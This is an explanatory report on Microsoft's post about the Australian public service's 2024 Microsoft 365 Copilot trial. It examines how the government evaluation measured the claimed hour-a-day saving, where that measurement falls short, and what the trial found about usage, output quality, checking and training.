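# Microsoft's report of Copilot productivity gains among Australian public servants

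## What did Microsoft report, and when?

On 23 October 2024 Microsoft Australia published *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants*, a post by Vivek Puthucode, its general manager for the public sector in Australia and New Zealand. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside the company's office software. Earlier that year, Australian public servants had tried it for six months, and Puthucode wrote that they reported saving up to an hour a day.

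Puthucode took the trial figures from the *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), not from a Microsoft study. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the federal agency that ran the trial, produced the evaluation with Nous Group, a consultancy, and released it the same day as Puthucode's post. The post was still online in October 2026, with its 2024 date.

### What Copilot is

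Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid add-on to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. A user types a request in ordinary language, and Copilot returns a draft, a summary, a list of follow-up actions or a spreadsheet formula.

The text comes from a large language model, a program that has learned from a great mass of writing to predict which words are likely to come next. On its own, such a model has no access to a department's files. Copilot supplies the relevant ones along with the request. The DTA describes the process in *Appendix A* of the evaluation, and Microsoft gives a similar account in its training material:

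1. The user types a request, or "prompt", in an application such as Word.
2. Copilot looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects an organisation's emails, files, chats, calendars and meetings. It can also search the web if the settings allow.
3. Copilot adds this material to the prompt and sends the expanded version to the language model. Microsoft calls this step "grounding".
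4. The language model generates a response.
5. Copilot runs security, privacy and compliance checks, which involve further calls to Microsoft Graph, and displays the response in the application. The user can then keep, change or discard it.

A public servant who missed a meeting, for example, can ask Copilot what the others agreed. Copilot sends the question and the meeting transcript to the model, which summarizes the transcript. Copilot can use only material that the user already has permission to open.

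Grounding makes an answer more specific but does not guarantee that it is right. In the evaluation's *Productivity* chapter, the DTA explains that the model predicts patterns and does not understand facts, so it sometimes produces plausible but false statements. Repeating a prompt will also almost always produce a different answer.

Microsoft has a separate workplace chatbot, Copilot Chat, which does not need the paid licence. The trial did not cover the free chat service that Microsoft offered at the time, formerly Bing Chat. That service had similar functions, but it was not part of Word or Outlook and did not use an agency's internal data. The paid product still links to internal data, a feature Microsoft now calls Work IQ. Microsoft's help page *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists Work IQ as available to users with the Copilot add-on licence.

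### The public service and the agency in charge

The Australian Public Service (APS) is the staff of Australia's federal departments and agencies. Junior and mid-level staff are ranked from APS 1 to APS 6. Above them are managers at Executive Levels 1 and 2 (EL 1 and EL 2), then the Senior Executive Service (SES). Work differs by rank. Staff at APS 3 and 4, who are often graduates, usually take notes, summarise papers and write first drafts, which are common uses of Copilot. The APS also groups jobs into "job families", such as policy, service delivery, and ICT and digital solutions. The DTA broke down many of the trial's results by rank and job family.

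The DTA advises the government on digital and ICT investment, including procurement, and sets policies and standards that apply across agencies. It was therefore the natural organiser of a trial across departments, and would later have to tell agencies how to interpret the result.

### From announcement to publication

Microsoft made Copilot generally available on 1 November 2023. Fifteen days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the trial at a meeting in San Francisco with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In the accompanying media release, *Australian Government collaboration with Microsoft on artificial intelligence*, his office described the trial as a partnership in which Microsoft would provide training, onboarding and help with implementation. His office also said Australia would be among the first governments in the world to deploy a generative AI service. Microsoft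 had recently promised to invest A$5 billion in cloud computing and AI infrastructure in Australia.

Why Copilot, and not some other product? The DTA wanted a stand-in for generative AI in general, and its reasons were largely practical:

- Many agencies already had the Microsoft applications, and their staff knew how to use them.
- The government had an existing purchasing contract with Microsoft, the Volume Sourcing Agreement, through which agencies could obtain licences quickly.
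- Copilot followed the access permissions that agencies had already set, which gave staff a controlled place to experiment.
- Its features were comparable to those of other off-the-shelf tools.

The DTA acknowledged that Copilot had limitations as a stand-in, and that the short timetable had required a product it could buy and deploy with confidence. According to Information Age's *Govt flags challenges of Microsoft Copilot AI trial*, the trial cost more than A$1.2 million, and a Senate committee questioned the DTA in August 2024 about the discounted deal behind it. The agency's chief executive, Chris Fechner, replied that the deal would not lock the public service into Microsoft's products.

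The trial ran from 1 January to 30 June 2024, but not every participant had Copilot for the full six months. Agencies received their licences at different times between January and the start of April, and some withheld them until they had finished their own security assessments. On 6 March 2024 the DTA reported over 7,400 participants in more than 50 agencies. By the DTA's count, Microsoft made 60 updates to Copilot after the trial began, and agencies did not all adopt them at the same time.

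Puthucode called the evaluation independent and said that Nous Group had completed it for the DTA. But the DTA, which organised the trial, also had a substantial part in evaluating it. In *Appendix B* of the evaluation, the agency says that it and Nous delivered the work jointly. The DTA designed the evaluation plan with the Treasury's Australian Centre for Evaluation, issued the first two of three surveys and interviewed participants. Nous finalised the plan, helped to design the last survey, ran the focus groups, analysed the data and wrote the final report.

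The DTA's slides for an industry briefing, *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial* (2024), list staff training and technical support as Microsoft's contribution. Microsoft could also attend meetings of the trial's Program Board as a non-voting observer, an arrangement the DTA settled after taking outside advice on conflicts of interest. The AI Steering Committee, a separate government body, was responsible for reviewing and endorsing the evaluation, not the board.

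Nous worked on the final report from 8 July to 24 August 2024. The report was published on 23 October, and the DTA briefed industry on 25 October.

### Microsoft's figures

Puthucode took nearly all of the post's numbers about the trial from the evaluation or from the DTA's statement that day. The table shows them beside the DTA's wording in the evaluation, including in the chapter on *Employee-related outcomes*.

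| Subject | Puthucode's post | The DTA evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the trial | 7,600 users in more than 60 agencies | 5,765 licences in 56 agencies (summary); over 7,769 licences in almost 60 agencies (*Appendix A*) |
| Time saved | Up to an hour a day over three activities | A perceived saving of around an hour a day on these activities |
| Use of the time | 40% used it for higher-value activities | 40% reported being able to move time to such activities |
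| Wish to keep Copilot | 86% | 86% |
| Optimism about Copilot | 77% | 77% |
| Training | 75% of those with three or more forms of training felt "the most confident" | 75% of this group felt confident, 28 percentage points more than those with one form |
| Daily use | A third of participants | A third of participants |

The counts of users and agencies differ, even among the government's own documents. Puthucode's figures of 7,600 users and "more than 60" agencies match the statement the DTA issued with the evaluation, so the discrepancy did not start with Microsoft.

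The headline figure of an hour a day covered three activities: summarising documents and meeting transcripts, drafting and rewriting, and searching for information. Puthucode wrote that the evaluation had "measured" these activities, but survey respondents estimated the time saving themselves. The wording also changes within the post, from "up to an hour a day" near the top to "the reported one-hour daily time savings" further down, which drops the upper limit. Lucy Poole, a general manager at the DTA, also left out the limit when she said on the same day that participants had saved an average of an hour a day on note-taking and administrative duties.

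In the evaluation, 40% of participants said they could put more time into work such as mentoring, strategic planning, dealing with stakeholders and improving products. Puthucode stayed closer to this finding than Poole, who described the figure as 40% of the time saved.

Puthucode also discussed training at length, presenting it as often the most important factor in successful adoption. He drew on both the trial and Microsoft's own *Work Trend Index*, which reported that the most advanced users of AI worldwide were 37% more likely to have had training in writing prompts. That figure is not specific to Australian public servants.

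### Concessions and hopes

Puthucode conceded in the post that use of Copilot had been "moderate", with only a third of participants using it daily, but he still called the reported time saving "compelling". He acknowledged that some participants worried about data security. Others feared that AI could displace or change jobs, weaken skills such as writing and harm the environment.

Puthucode answered some of these worries with Microsoft's own views. He wrote that Copilot could help protect sensitive information and that AI in work tools would create net new jobs in the longer term. The trial provided no evidence for the claim about jobs, and could hardly have done so in six months. He did not mention that, according to the DTA's summary, staff had to spend time checking and editing Copilot's output, which cancelled some of the savings, or that some participants were concerned about dependence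 on a single vendor. He wrote that Copilot in Excel had improved since the trial, but did not say that participants had found its performance there poor.

Some of the benefits in the post are hopes for the future. Puthucode saw "significant potential" for faster Cabinet submissions (the papers that ministers take to Cabinet for a decision), deeper analysis of trends to inform policy, and quicker development of skills among early-career staff. The trial did not measure any of these. The closest support for the first is in *Employee-related outcomes*, where the DTA lists "drafting content for business cases and Cabinet Submissions" among the novel uses that some participants had identified. The DTA does not estimate the time saved or indicate that any submission reached Cabinet sooner.

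The post's statement on accessibility has a somewhat firmer basis, since Puthucode quoted it from the evaluation. The DTA wrote there that generative AI "could improve inclusivity and accessibility in the workplace", particularly for neurodiverse staff, staff with a disability, and those from diverse cultural and language backgrounds. Puthucode's opening summary turned this possibility into a finding that Copilot "can make workplaces more inclusive".

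He also predicted that both usage and time savings would "continue to improve" with more attention to training. The link the evaluation found between training and confidence gives some reason to expect usage to improve, but the trial did not follow participants beyond July 2024.

Microsoft sells Copilot licences, so it had a commercial interest in a favourable reading of the trial. It later cited the trial as evidence of productivity gains in *Enabling the next phase of digital government in Australia*, a post about a five-year government agreement. Computer Weekly reported that the agreement includes Copilot and starts on 1 July 2026.

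## How was the "hour a day" measured, and how far can it be trusted?

The hour a day comes from one question in a survey that the evaluators ran in July 2024, just after the trial ended. Participants estimated how much time Copilot had saved them on each of several tasks, and the evaluators averaged the answers. Nobody timed the work, so the figure is entirely self-reported. The estimates are better evidence of which tasks people found quicker than of how many minutes they saved.

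### How the evaluators gathered evidence

More than 2,000 participants contributed through surveys, interviews or focus groups. The DTA gives the dates and numbers in *Appendix B* and in its summary report:

| Activity | Dates in 2024 | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-use survey | 29 February to 11 April | 1,556 responses |
| DTA interviews with participants | 7 March to 13 May | 24 interviews |
| "Pulse" survey, midway | 3 to 17 May | 1,159 responses |
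| Nous focus groups | 24 June to 19 July | 17 groups |
| Post-use survey | 2 to 12 July | 831 responses |
| Review of agencies' own reports | 19 to 26 July | 6 evaluations |

Nous also held eight or nine interviews with selected agencies (the DTA gives both numbers), and the evaluators used a register where agencies had logged technical problems. Nous used its own generative AI tools to look for themes in the interview and focus group transcripts, while its staff identified the findings. This material helps explain why people liked or distrusted Copilot, but the averages in hours come only from the post-use survey.

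There was no earlier figure to compare with those averages. The post-use survey repeated three questions from the previous surveys, but the question about hours was not one of them.

There was also no comparison group of similar staff working without Copilot, which could have been used to estimate how long the same work would take without the tool. Instead, respondents had to guess. Someone who had summarised a report with Copilot in ten minutes, for example, had to guess how long it would have taken by hand. The rollout was staggered, so agencies still waiting for licences could have provided a rough comparison, but the evaluators did not use them that way.

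The trial did not benchmark the accuracy of Copilot's output either, as the DTA confirmed in its *Copilot trial evaluation briefing*, a set of answers to questions from industry and public servants. This matters for the time savings because a respondent who missed an error in a summary could report a bigger saving than one who found and fixed it.

### From answers to hours

The DTA has published the questionnaire. Respondents saw a list of nine activities, plus "other", and for each one they estimated "how many hours per day" Copilot had helped them save on average. They could choose one of these answers:

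- Copilot had added time
- 0
- 0.5 to 1 hour
- 1 to 2 hours
- 2 to 3 hours
- 3 to 4 hours
- more than 4 hours
- not applicable, because the job did not involve the task.

A note in the *Productivity* chapter describes how the evaluators turned these answers into averages. For each activity, they:

1. replaced each bracket with its midpoint, so that "0.5 to 1" became 0.75 hours and "1 to 2" became 1.5
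2. multiplied each midpoint by the number of people who had chosen that bracket, and added up the results
3. divided the total by the number of respondents.

Suppose ten people answer for one activity. Four choose 0 hours, three choose 0.5 to 1, two choose 1 to 2 and one chooses 2 to 3. The total is (4 × 0) + (3 × 0.75) + (2 × 1.5) + (1 × 2.5) = 7.75 hours, and the average is about 0.78 hours, or 47 minutes. Four of the ten saved nothing, and one person accounts for almost a third of the total.

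The DTA's note gives "0, 1-4, 5-8, 9-12" as examples of the brackets, but these do not match the published questionnaire. Ranges that wide would make more sense as hours per week, which the evaluators would then have had to convert into daily figures. But the questionnaire and the captions of the results tables both refer to hours per day, so no conversion should have been necessary. The DTA does not explain the examples, which may come from another question or an earlier draft.

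The brackets are also coarse. Someone who saved ten or fifteen minutes a day had to choose between nothing and at least half an hour, which the evaluators would have counted as 45 minutes. Small savings are plausible, since Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which used a comparison group in its Copilot trial, estimated an average saving of 19 minutes a day. The top bracket, "more than 4 hours", has no midpoint, and the DTA does not give the value it used. One such answer among ten respondents would add at least 0.4 hours to the average.

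It is also unclear how the evaluators treated people who said that Copilot had added time. They seem to have included these people in the average. For preparing slides, 7% of 620 respondents (about 43 people) reported added time. Excluding them would have left about 577 answers, but the average is based on 605. The evaluators may have counted them as zero or as a negative number, and zero would make the average slightly too high.

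People who chose "not applicable" seem to be left out of the averages, since the number of answers varies from 735 for summarising to 393 for computer code. Each average therefore describes people whose jobs include the task.

### The results by task, rank and job family

The evaluation's "hour a day" comes from a table of results for 330 people who completed both the pre-use and post-use surveys. They reported average savings of 1.1 hours a day on summarising, 1.0 on first drafts, 0.9 on meeting minutes and 0.8 on searching for information. The table omits preparing slides and lists "preliminary data analysis" twice, at 0.5 and 0.6 hours, so one of those two rows is presumably meant to be preparing slides.

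The DTA also broke down the answers of a larger group, and the averages are much the same. In the table below, the "all" column comes from the breakdown by job family and the other columns from the breakdown by rank.

| Activity (average hours saved per day) | All | APS 3–6 | EL 1 | EL 2 | SES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising information | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Preparing a first draft | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
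| Preparing meeting minutes | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Searching for information | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Preliminary data analysis | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Preparing slides | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Writing or reviewing code | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Communicating outside meetings | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Attending meetings | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

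The ranking of tasks by time saved is plausible, because Copilot works with text and respondents reported the largest savings in condensing or producing text. More than half reported saving at least half an hour on each of the top four activities, while fewer than half did so on data analysis, slides, digital communication or code. Only 3% said Copilot added time to summarising, drafting or searching, compared with 6% for data analysis and code and 7% for slides.

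Searching is one of the three tasks behind the headline, although meeting minutes scored higher. The DTA may have thought of minutes as a kind of summarising, since the questionnaire gives them as an example under "summarising existing information". It also lists them as a separate activity, so a respondent could easily have reported the same saving twice.

The clearest difference between ranks is in first drafts, where APS 3–6 and EL 1 staff reported saving about 20 minutes more than EL 2 and SES staff. The survey offers little support for the DTA's suggestion that junior staff, such as those at APS 3 and 4, gain more because they are not yet efficient at these tasks. Less than a fifth of respondents in the APS 3–6 group were at APS 3 or 4, and more than half were at APS 6, one step below the executive levels. EL 1 managers also reported almost the same savings as the APS 3–6 group.

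Differences between job families were even smaller. ICT and digital staff reported saving 1.12 hours on first drafts, against 0.94 to 0.96 for the other groups. The DTA writes that ICT and digital staff estimated the highest savings across all activities, but in its table the "technical" group, which includes researchers, engineers and compliance staff, reported slightly higher savings on summarising, searching and code.

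### Is it really an hour every day?

The DTA warns that the figures in its table "likely quote the upper bound" of what Copilot could save, because they assume that staff perform the tasks every day. Many do not. If Copilot saves a policy officer an hour on each first draft, and the officer writes two a week, the saving averages 24 minutes per working day. With one draft a week, it averages 12 minutes.

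Whether this warning applies depends on how people understood the question. Anyone who took "on average, per day" literally would already have spread an occasional saving over the whole week, so their answer would need no further reduction. Others may have given the time they saved on a typical occasion. The answers suggest that many people did this, or overestimated for some other reason.

The evidence for this is that the nine averages add up to 6.3 hours, or most of a working day. The total is that high partly because each average leaves out the people who did not do the task. But even if those people are counted as saving nothing, the answers work out to an average saving of about five hours a day across the 831 respondents. That is not credible, especially since the DTA's usage figures show that two-thirds of respondents did not use Copilot daily. Some people must have described only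 the days on which they did a task, counted the same time under two headings or guessed too high. The averages therefore cannot be added up to give a daily total.

In the evaluation's overarching findings, the DTA refers to gains of around an hour "when completing one of these 3 activities", which fits the data fairly well. Puthucode wrote that participants saved up to an hour a day "over these three activities", which reads as a combined total. Respondents never gave a combined total, and adding the three averages would give 2.8 hours. The DTA's own wording is also inconsistent, as the summary report uses both "up to an hour" when doing the tasks and "around an hour a day for these tasks".

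"Up to" is also misleading because the hour is an average, not a maximum. The answers behind it ranged from a loss of time to a saving of more than four hours. A person's real daily saving across all tasks could be well below an hour or above it, and the survey does not show which is more common.

### Whom do the answers represent?

Agencies volunteered for the trial, and staff either volunteered or were chosen by their agency, so the participants were not a random sample of the public service. This creates a risk of selection bias, meaning that the people studied may differ from those to whom the result is applied. Staff who expect a tool to be useful are more likely to ask for it, keep using it and say that it saves them time.

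The DTA accepts that its participants were probably more positive about Copilot than their colleagues. In the pre-use survey, 66% were familiar with generative AI and 73% were already optimistic about Copilot, compared with 77% at the end of the trial. The term "pre-use" is loose, because the survey opened two months after the first agencies received their licences.

The two surveys also had different sets of respondents. According to the DTA's *Appendix C*, the Commonwealth Superannuation Corporation supplied 100 responses to the first survey and none to the last. Responses from the Department of Finance rose from fewer than five to 107. The rise from 73% to 77% may therefore reflect the change in respondents as much as any change of mind.

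For a fairer comparison, the evaluators used the 330 people who had completed both surveys. Respondents had entered an ID issued by their agency, which kept them anonymous to the DTA and presumably made the matching possible. Before the trial, 75% of this group expected Copilot to speed up their work, and afterwards 74% thought it had. The same group became less positive on other points. The share who thought Copilot would reduce their mental effort on tedious tasks fell from 84% to 73%, and the share who thought it would reduce their time in emails fell from 43% to 30%. Even if these respondents were enthusiasts, they were willing to report disappointment, which makes it less likely that their answers about speed simply repeated their expectations.

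Most participants did not answer the final survey. Its 831 responses equal 14% of the 5,765 licences in the DTA's summary report. The DTA attributes this to a shorter survey window and to fatigue, since many agencies were running their own evaluations at the same time. People who had given up on Copilot may also have been less inclined to respond. Only 1% of respondents said they had not used Copilot, so either nearly everyone with a licence tried it or those who did not stayed away from the survey.

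The responses also came mostly from a few agencies. *Appendix C* lists 21 agencies for the final survey (the accompanying text says twenty), and five of them supplied 63% of the responses. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources supplied the most, with 142, and the DTA's own staff supplied another 55. These two agencies jointly led the government's AI taskforce, which supported the trial, and together they account for almost a quarter of the responses. Their staff were not typical of the APS in their exposure to AI, though they may have judged Copilot as fairly as anyone else.

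### Managers and ICT staff

The DTA's *Appendix* to the summary report compares respondents with the whole public service. Some of the gaps are large:

| Group | Share of the APS | Share of final survey |
|---|---|---|
| SES | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| EL 2 | 9.0% | 20.2% |
| EL 1 | 20.8% | 34.0% |
| APS 5–6 | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| APS 1–4 | 30.2% | 8.5% |
| ICT and digital solutions | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Policy | 7.9% | 14.4% |
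| Service delivery | 25.5% | 4.0% |

Managers and executives were almost 60% of the respondents but less than a third of the workforce. The share of respondents who worked in ICT was more than four times ICT's share of the workforce, while the share who worked in service delivery was less than a sixth of that group's share of the workforce.

Weighting each group by its share of the real workforce can correct for some of this, though for rank the correction makes little difference. The averages in the DTA's table by rank are plain means of the four group figures. For searching, for example, (0.83 + 0.84 + 0.63 + 0.61) ÷ 4 = 0.73. Breakdowns of the same survey elsewhere in the evaluation include 305 people at APS 3–6 and 43 in the SES, so a plain mean gives each senior executive about seven times the influence of a junior or mid-level colleague.

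With weights that match the APS, leaving out APS 1–2, for whom there are no figures, the averages change as follows:

| Activity | Plain mean by rank (hours) | Reweighted to the APS (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| First drafts | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| Meeting minutes | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Searching | 0.73 | 0.81 |

All four averages rise, by at most about eight minutes, so the surplus of managers did not inflate the hour-a-day estimate. Doing the same with the four job groups lowers the averages by no more than two minutes on any of these activities.

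This is only partly reassuring, because reweighting assumes that the people who answered are typical of others in their group. An EL 1 manager who volunteered for the trial, for example, is assumed to have saved as much time as one who didn't volunteer would have. If enthusiasm biased the answers, it did so at every rank, and reweighting doesn't remove that bias.

Service delivery is a harder case because the evaluators merged its staff with policy and program management. Service delivery makes up about 61% of that combined group in the actual workforce, but made up only about 15%, or some 33 people, in the survey. The group's average therefore mostly reflects the opinions of policy officers and project managers, and reweighting the published figures cannot produce an estimate for the quarter of the APS that delivers services. The survey also did not establish how much of their day service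 delivery staff spend drafting and summarising.

### What the margin of error covers

The DTA writes that the sample was large enough to keep the margin of error within 5% at a 95% confidence level. The arithmetic is correct for the full survey. For a percentage based on a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*). That is 3.4 percentage points for the 831 responses and 5.4, slightly over the limit, for the 330 matched respondents.

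But the formula accounts only for chance error, which occurs because a random sample may contain a slightly higher share of satisfied users than the population does. It assumes that every user was equally likely to answer. A larger sample reduces chance error but does not correct for differences between people who answer and people who do not.

If half of all licence holders saved an hour a day and the other half saved nothing, the true average would be 30 minutes. But if the people who saved time were three times as likely as the others to fill in the survey, they would make up 75% of respondents, and the survey average would be 45 minutes. Ten times as many responses would narrow the margin of error, but the average would still be 45 minutes.

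The DTA's statement also applies to percentages, such as the 86% who wanted to keep Copilot. It gives no margin of error for the average hours, which depend on how much individual answers varied and on the values chosen for the brackets.

### How many people took part?

The exact response rate is unknown because the government has never settled on the number of participants. The DTA's counts range from 5,765 licences to over 7,769. Shortly after the trial ended, InnovationAus' *DTA in talks with Microsoft over future Copilot use* put the total at more than 7,700 public servants from 52 agencies.

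Both 5,765 and 7,769 are the DTA's figures for licences distributed, so the discrepancy does not come from counting licences in one case and people in the other. Some agencies may have joined late or returned licences, but the DTA has not published a reconciliation. Its list of participating agencies does not resolve the discrepancy because it is incomplete. It names only 45 and omits at least two whose staff answered the final survey, Infrastructure Australia and the radiation safety agency. An OECD analyst still used the lower figure in August 2026 for an entry in the organisation's database of AI policies.

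The difference between the licence counts matters little for the hour-a-day figure. Responses to the final survey covered 11% of licences using the highest count and 14% using the lowest, leaving at least 85% without a response.

### The evaluators' reply

The DTA acknowledges these weaknesses in *Appendix B*, where it warns of selection bias and says that self-assessment can overestimate or underestimate savings, so the estimates "may not accurately reflect Copilot's actual productivity impacts". In their defence, the evaluators say they checked their results, where possible, against other agencies' evaluations and outside research.

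The checks that the DTA describes in the *Productivity* chapter support part of the result. The Australian Taxation Office and the Department of Home Affairs also found that Copilot could help with tasks such as taking minutes. These findings suggest where Copilot saves time, but they don't confirm that it saves an hour a day. The agency evaluations drew on people in the same trial, so they could share its bias towards volunteers.

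Managers provided a limited second check, since they could see their teams' work from the outside. About 65% of the 209 managers in the final survey thought Copilot had improved their teams' efficiency and quality. But they were also trial participants, and in the survey held midway through the trial, 61% of managers could not confidently recognise which work Copilot had produced, which would make it hard for them to judge how much time it saved.

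## What else did the trial find about use, quality and risk?

Most participants wanted to keep Copilot, but they used it for a few kinds of task and usually not every day. More of them said it sped up their work than said it improved the quality, and checking and rewriting the output used up some of the time saved. The trial also exposed problems with file access and record-keeping.

### How people used it

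Of the 811 people who said how often they used Copilot, 46% used it a few times a week and 21% a few times a month. The "third" who used it daily were the 26% who used it a few times a day and the 6% who used it for most of the day. The DTA found similar rates across ranks and job families, although SES and EL 2 staff used meeting summaries more, perhaps because they attend more meetings.

Most of the activity was in Teams and Word. The DTA's data tables give the share of respondents who used each feature at least a few times a month:

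| Application | Most-used feature | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Meeting summaries | 72% |
| Word | Summaries; rewriting (the same share for each) | 71% |
| Copilot's own chat window | General queries | 58% |
| Outlook | Help with drafting | 43% |
| PowerPoint | Creating content | 33% |
| Excel | Data analysis | 20% |

In the same survey, 86% of respondents wanted to keep Copilot and 5% did not. This is compatible with moderate use, because agencies paid for the licences, so users would have reason to keep a tool that helped them only twice a week.

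People who used Copilot only a few times a month told the evaluators that a poor first experience had put them off, or that checking and editing its output took longer than doing the work themselves. Others lacked confidence or could not find time for training. The DTA had chosen Copilot partly because staff already knew the Microsoft applications, but focus group participants often forgot it was there because it was not obvious on the screen. Some also forgot to record the meetings they wanted it to summarise.

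Copilot was weakest in Excel, where almost a third of respondents to the mid-trial survey said it had not met their expectations. Users had to arrange their data in tables first, and Copilot often could not complete the request or only suggested a formula for them to enter. The DTA's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* reports that in Word, by contrast, Copilot could not recognise data in tables.

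Limited access held back Copilot's use in Outlook, because its features needed the newest desktop version or the web version, and many participants did not have the new desktop version. Some copied emails into Word or Teams to get help with them. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* said the access problem was not Microsoft's fault. That is only partly right, since the DTA notes that Microsoft had planned to release updates for the new Outlook first and for the classic version later.

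According to the DTA, Microsoft ran Copilot on a version of GPT-3.5 until May 2024, partway through the trial, and then on GPT-4 Turbo, which accepted longer prompts and could return longer answers. The midway survey ran from 3 to 17 May, so its ratings of Copilot in Excel mostly reflect the older model. Puthucode's claim that Copilot in Excel has improved since then is plausible, but he gave no test results, and the trial ended too early to test it.

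About 16% of respondents to the final survey also used other generative AI tools at work, such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. Of these, 44% thought the other tools met their needs better and 24% preferred Copilot. They used the other tools for code, images, complex documents and searches of research databases. People often look for a second tool because the first didn't meet their needs, so this group probably rated Copilot lower than the average user would have.

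### Expectations and experience

Before and after the trial, the evaluators asked participants how much they agreed with ten statements. The figures below cover the 330 people who completed both surveys and count everyone who agreed at least somewhat. An asterisk marks a change that the DTA found statistically significant.

| Copilot would help me, or did help me, to... | Expected | Experienced | Change (points) |
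|---|---|---|---|
| spend less mental effort on tedious tasks* | 84% | 73% | −11 |
| work better overall ("a net positive") | 78% | 76% | −2 |
| complete tasks faster | 75% | 74% | −1 |
| enhance my work through its suggestions* | 75% | 71% | −4 |
| find information quickly* | 72% | 64% | −8 |
| improve the quality of my work | 62% | 63% | +1 |
| free up focus time for important work* | 61% | 55% | −6 |
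| spend less time in emails* | 43% | 30% | −13 |
| switch less between tasks | 29% | 28% | −1 |
| attend fewer meetings* | 25% | 12% | −13 |

The DTA writes in one place that participants' initial optimism was "largely met" and in another that their expectations were "unmet". Each statement fits part of the table, where expectations of speed, quality and a net benefit held up but more specific hopes, for tasks such as finding information and getting through email, were disappointed.

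The DTA also describes the changes for emails and meetings as falls of 32% and 54%, and iTnews repeated these figures. These relative changes sound more dramatic than a drop of 13 percentage points. Few people had expected Copilot to reduce their meetings in the first place. Participants in the evaluators' consultations attributed some of the high hopes to marketing that presented generative AI as a major time-saver.

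### Speed, quality and better use of time

Of all respondents to the final survey, 69% agreed that Copilot had made them faster, and 61% agreed that it had improved the quality of their work. The 330 people in the table above were slightly more positive, so the comparison with expectations is probably biased in Copilot's favour.

Information Age subtracted the second figure from 100% and reported that 39% did not think Copilot had enhanced the quality of their work. The arithmetic is correct, but the result includes people who chose "neutral", so it is not the share who thought their work had got worse.

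Improvements in quality varied by task in much the same way as time savings. More than half of respondents reported better summaries, first drafts, meeting minutes and searches, while fewer than half reported better data analysis, slides, messages or code. Even in the first group of tasks, the DTA found that more people saved time than improved the result. The quality findings are based on users' own opinions of work they had helped to produce.

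In the final survey, about 65% of managers saw an improvement in their teams' work and fewer than 3% saw a decline. Managers mentioned quicker briefing material and, in focus groups, more consistent writing. But iStart's *Treasury Copilot trial* reports that 59% of managers in the Treasury's own evaluation saw no impact on work processes.

In the final survey, 41% of respondents agreed that Copilot had enabled them to move time to tasks that were "higher value and/or more complex". The DTA usually rounds this to 40%. The survey question did not measure how much time they had moved or separate valuable work from complex work. Far more respondents (69%) said they worked faster. Some may have saved time in pieces too small to use for anything else, and others may have done more of the same work.

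### Checking, rewriting and searching

Most focus group participants had found errors in Copilot's output, typically believable but ill-informed statements, so many people carefully checked everything it produced. One ICT worker quoted by the DTA wrote that the need to double-check "significantly impacts any time savings made". Even close reading may miss a plausible error. To find it, the user has to check the original document, and people often used Copilot to avoid reading that document.

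Participants also spent time rewriting Copilot's drafts. Copilot could not reproduce the standard style of Australian Government documents, and some participants had to rework drafts heavily before senior colleagues would accept the tone. Follow-up prompts could bring a draft closer to this style, but some participants did not think this was worth the effort. Focus group participants would not use Copilot for important documents. In a mid-trial survey by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 60% of participants said they had to make a moderate to significant number of edits.

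Searches through the Teams chat often returned outdated or irrelevant documents. Copilot could not prioritise files from the user's own team, so it drew on the whole organisation. It gave at most three sources per answer and did not show why it had selected them, which made answers harder to check.

For a small minority, these drawbacks outweighed the benefits. The DTA's "up to 7%" is the share of people who reported that Copilot added time to preparing slides, the task with the highest such share. The DTA does not give the share who lost time on at least one task, which could be higher than 7% if different people lost time on different tasks.

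Poor checking matters more if supervisors cannot tell which documents need it. In the midway survey, 61% of managers doubted that they could identify Copilot's output, and the DTA warns that this could lead to inaccurate policy advice. The survey did not test whether managers could identify it, and a Copilot draft that someone has checked and rewritten well should be hard to recognise anyway. The finding is a reason for staff to check their work before sending it to managers, but it does not show that bad drafts were getting through.

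### What the training result means

In the final survey, 75% of people with three or more forms of training felt fairly or very confident in using Copilot, 28 percentage points more than those with only one. The DTA writes in its *Executive summary* that training "significantly enhanced" confidence, but the survey can only show that the two were correlated.

One reason is how the evaluators counted training. The questionnaire asked "How did you learn to use Copilot?" and offered these answers:

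- training from the agency
- training from Microsoft
- resources found on the internet
- experimenting with Copilot
- other.

Someone who attended one agency session, read a few web pages and tried things out could therefore count as having three forms of training. So the number of forms partly measures a person's interest in Copilot, and interested people are likely to become more confident with or without a course. Confidence may also lead to more training, since confident people are more willing to experiment. Agencies also differed, and where leaders encouraged Copilot use, staff may have had both more training and more practice.

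An agency could separate these explanations by offering a course to a random half of its licence holders and comparing the two halves a few months later. It should also test their skill, because confident people can still miss errors. The trial didn't assign training at random or test skill. iTnews reported that people with more training used Copilot more, but the DTA's result is about confidence, not how often people used it.

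Training may still be worthwhile. Most people (76%) who attended a session run by Microsoft or their agency found it useful. Focus group participants complained that Microsoft's sessions focused too much on features and that some trainers did not know enough about the public service to answer specific questions. Several had learned more from their agencies' informal sessions, where colleagues swapped examples. These comments support Puthucode's advice to tailor training to people's roles, but the evaluators did not examine his prediction that more training will increase the time saved.

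### Accessibility

The DTA based its statement that generative AI could improve accessibility on participants' comments. Its *Unintended outcomes* reports that focus group participants often said Copilot could simplify technical material or translate documents into a person's preferred language. Others used it to check their grammar and tone. The evaluators did not compare results for staff with and without a disability. The idea has some further support from the Treasury, which, according to iStart, noticed benefits for neurodivergent staff and for people who had missed work through illness.

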